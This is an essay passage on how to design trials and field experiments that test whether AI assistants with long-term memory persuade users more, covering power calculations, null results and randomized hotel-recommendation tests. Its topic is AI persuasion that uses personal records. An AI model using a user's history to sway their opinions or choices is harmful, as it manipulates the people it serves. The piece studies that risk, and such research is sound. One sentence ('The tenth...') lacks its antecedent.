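Suppose a trial has 200 people talk with a model that has a year of their history and 200 talk with one that has none. If the true gain from long memory is 1 percentage point, more than twice the gain in the UK experiments, the trial has only about a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. A nonsignificant result would therefore not rule out a gain of that size.

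The tenth would exaggerate the gain, since only an estimate of at least 2.9 percentage points would be significant. If journals and newspapers prefer significant results, most people will hear about the exaggerated one.

A null result is informative only if its confidence interval excludes gains that would matter. An estimate of zero would rule out gains larger than about 0.7 percentage points with 3,500 people per group, but only gains larger than 2.9 points with 200 per group.

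Even a large trial can be too narrow if it uses a single issue, prompt or record format. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* attributes about 76% of the variation in its studies' results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Those studies compared the persuasiveness of AI and humans, but I see no reason to expect the effects of personalization to vary less. Personal data can add little on an issue with one overwhelmingly good argument, so the trial should draw from hundreds of issues, as the UK experiments did.

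### What companies could learn from real use

Only data from ordinary use, not experiments with paid participants, can show whether personalization helps an AI get people's attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them.

Companies that run assistants could test whether memory makes an assistant more persuasive by giving a new or improved memory feature to a random half of users first. They would need an outcome that doesn't require hidden political persuasion. For example, when a user asks for a hotel and two are equally suitable, the assistant could recommend one at random. The company could then check whether users take the recommendation more often when the assistant has their history. With a million such decisions in each group, the company could detect a difference of about 0.2 percentage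 points.

Opinions are harder to measure in the field because few users answer surveys. If each group had a million users and 2% replied, the 20,000 answers per group would be enough to detect a gain of about 0.42 percentage points. But users with memory might be more willing to reply than users without it, in which case the two groups of respondents would not be comparable.

To isolate the effect of tailoring, an AI company could leave memory on for everyone and randomly decide, for each recommendation, whether the model can see its record of the user when it writes. Users would have the same assistant and the same history with it, so a difference in how often they took the recommendation would come from what the model did with the record. A randomized launch of memory would combine the effect of tailoring with any extra use or trust that memory brings. Comparing users who keep memory on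 with users who switch it off would be much less useful, since people who switch it off may trust AI less to begin with.
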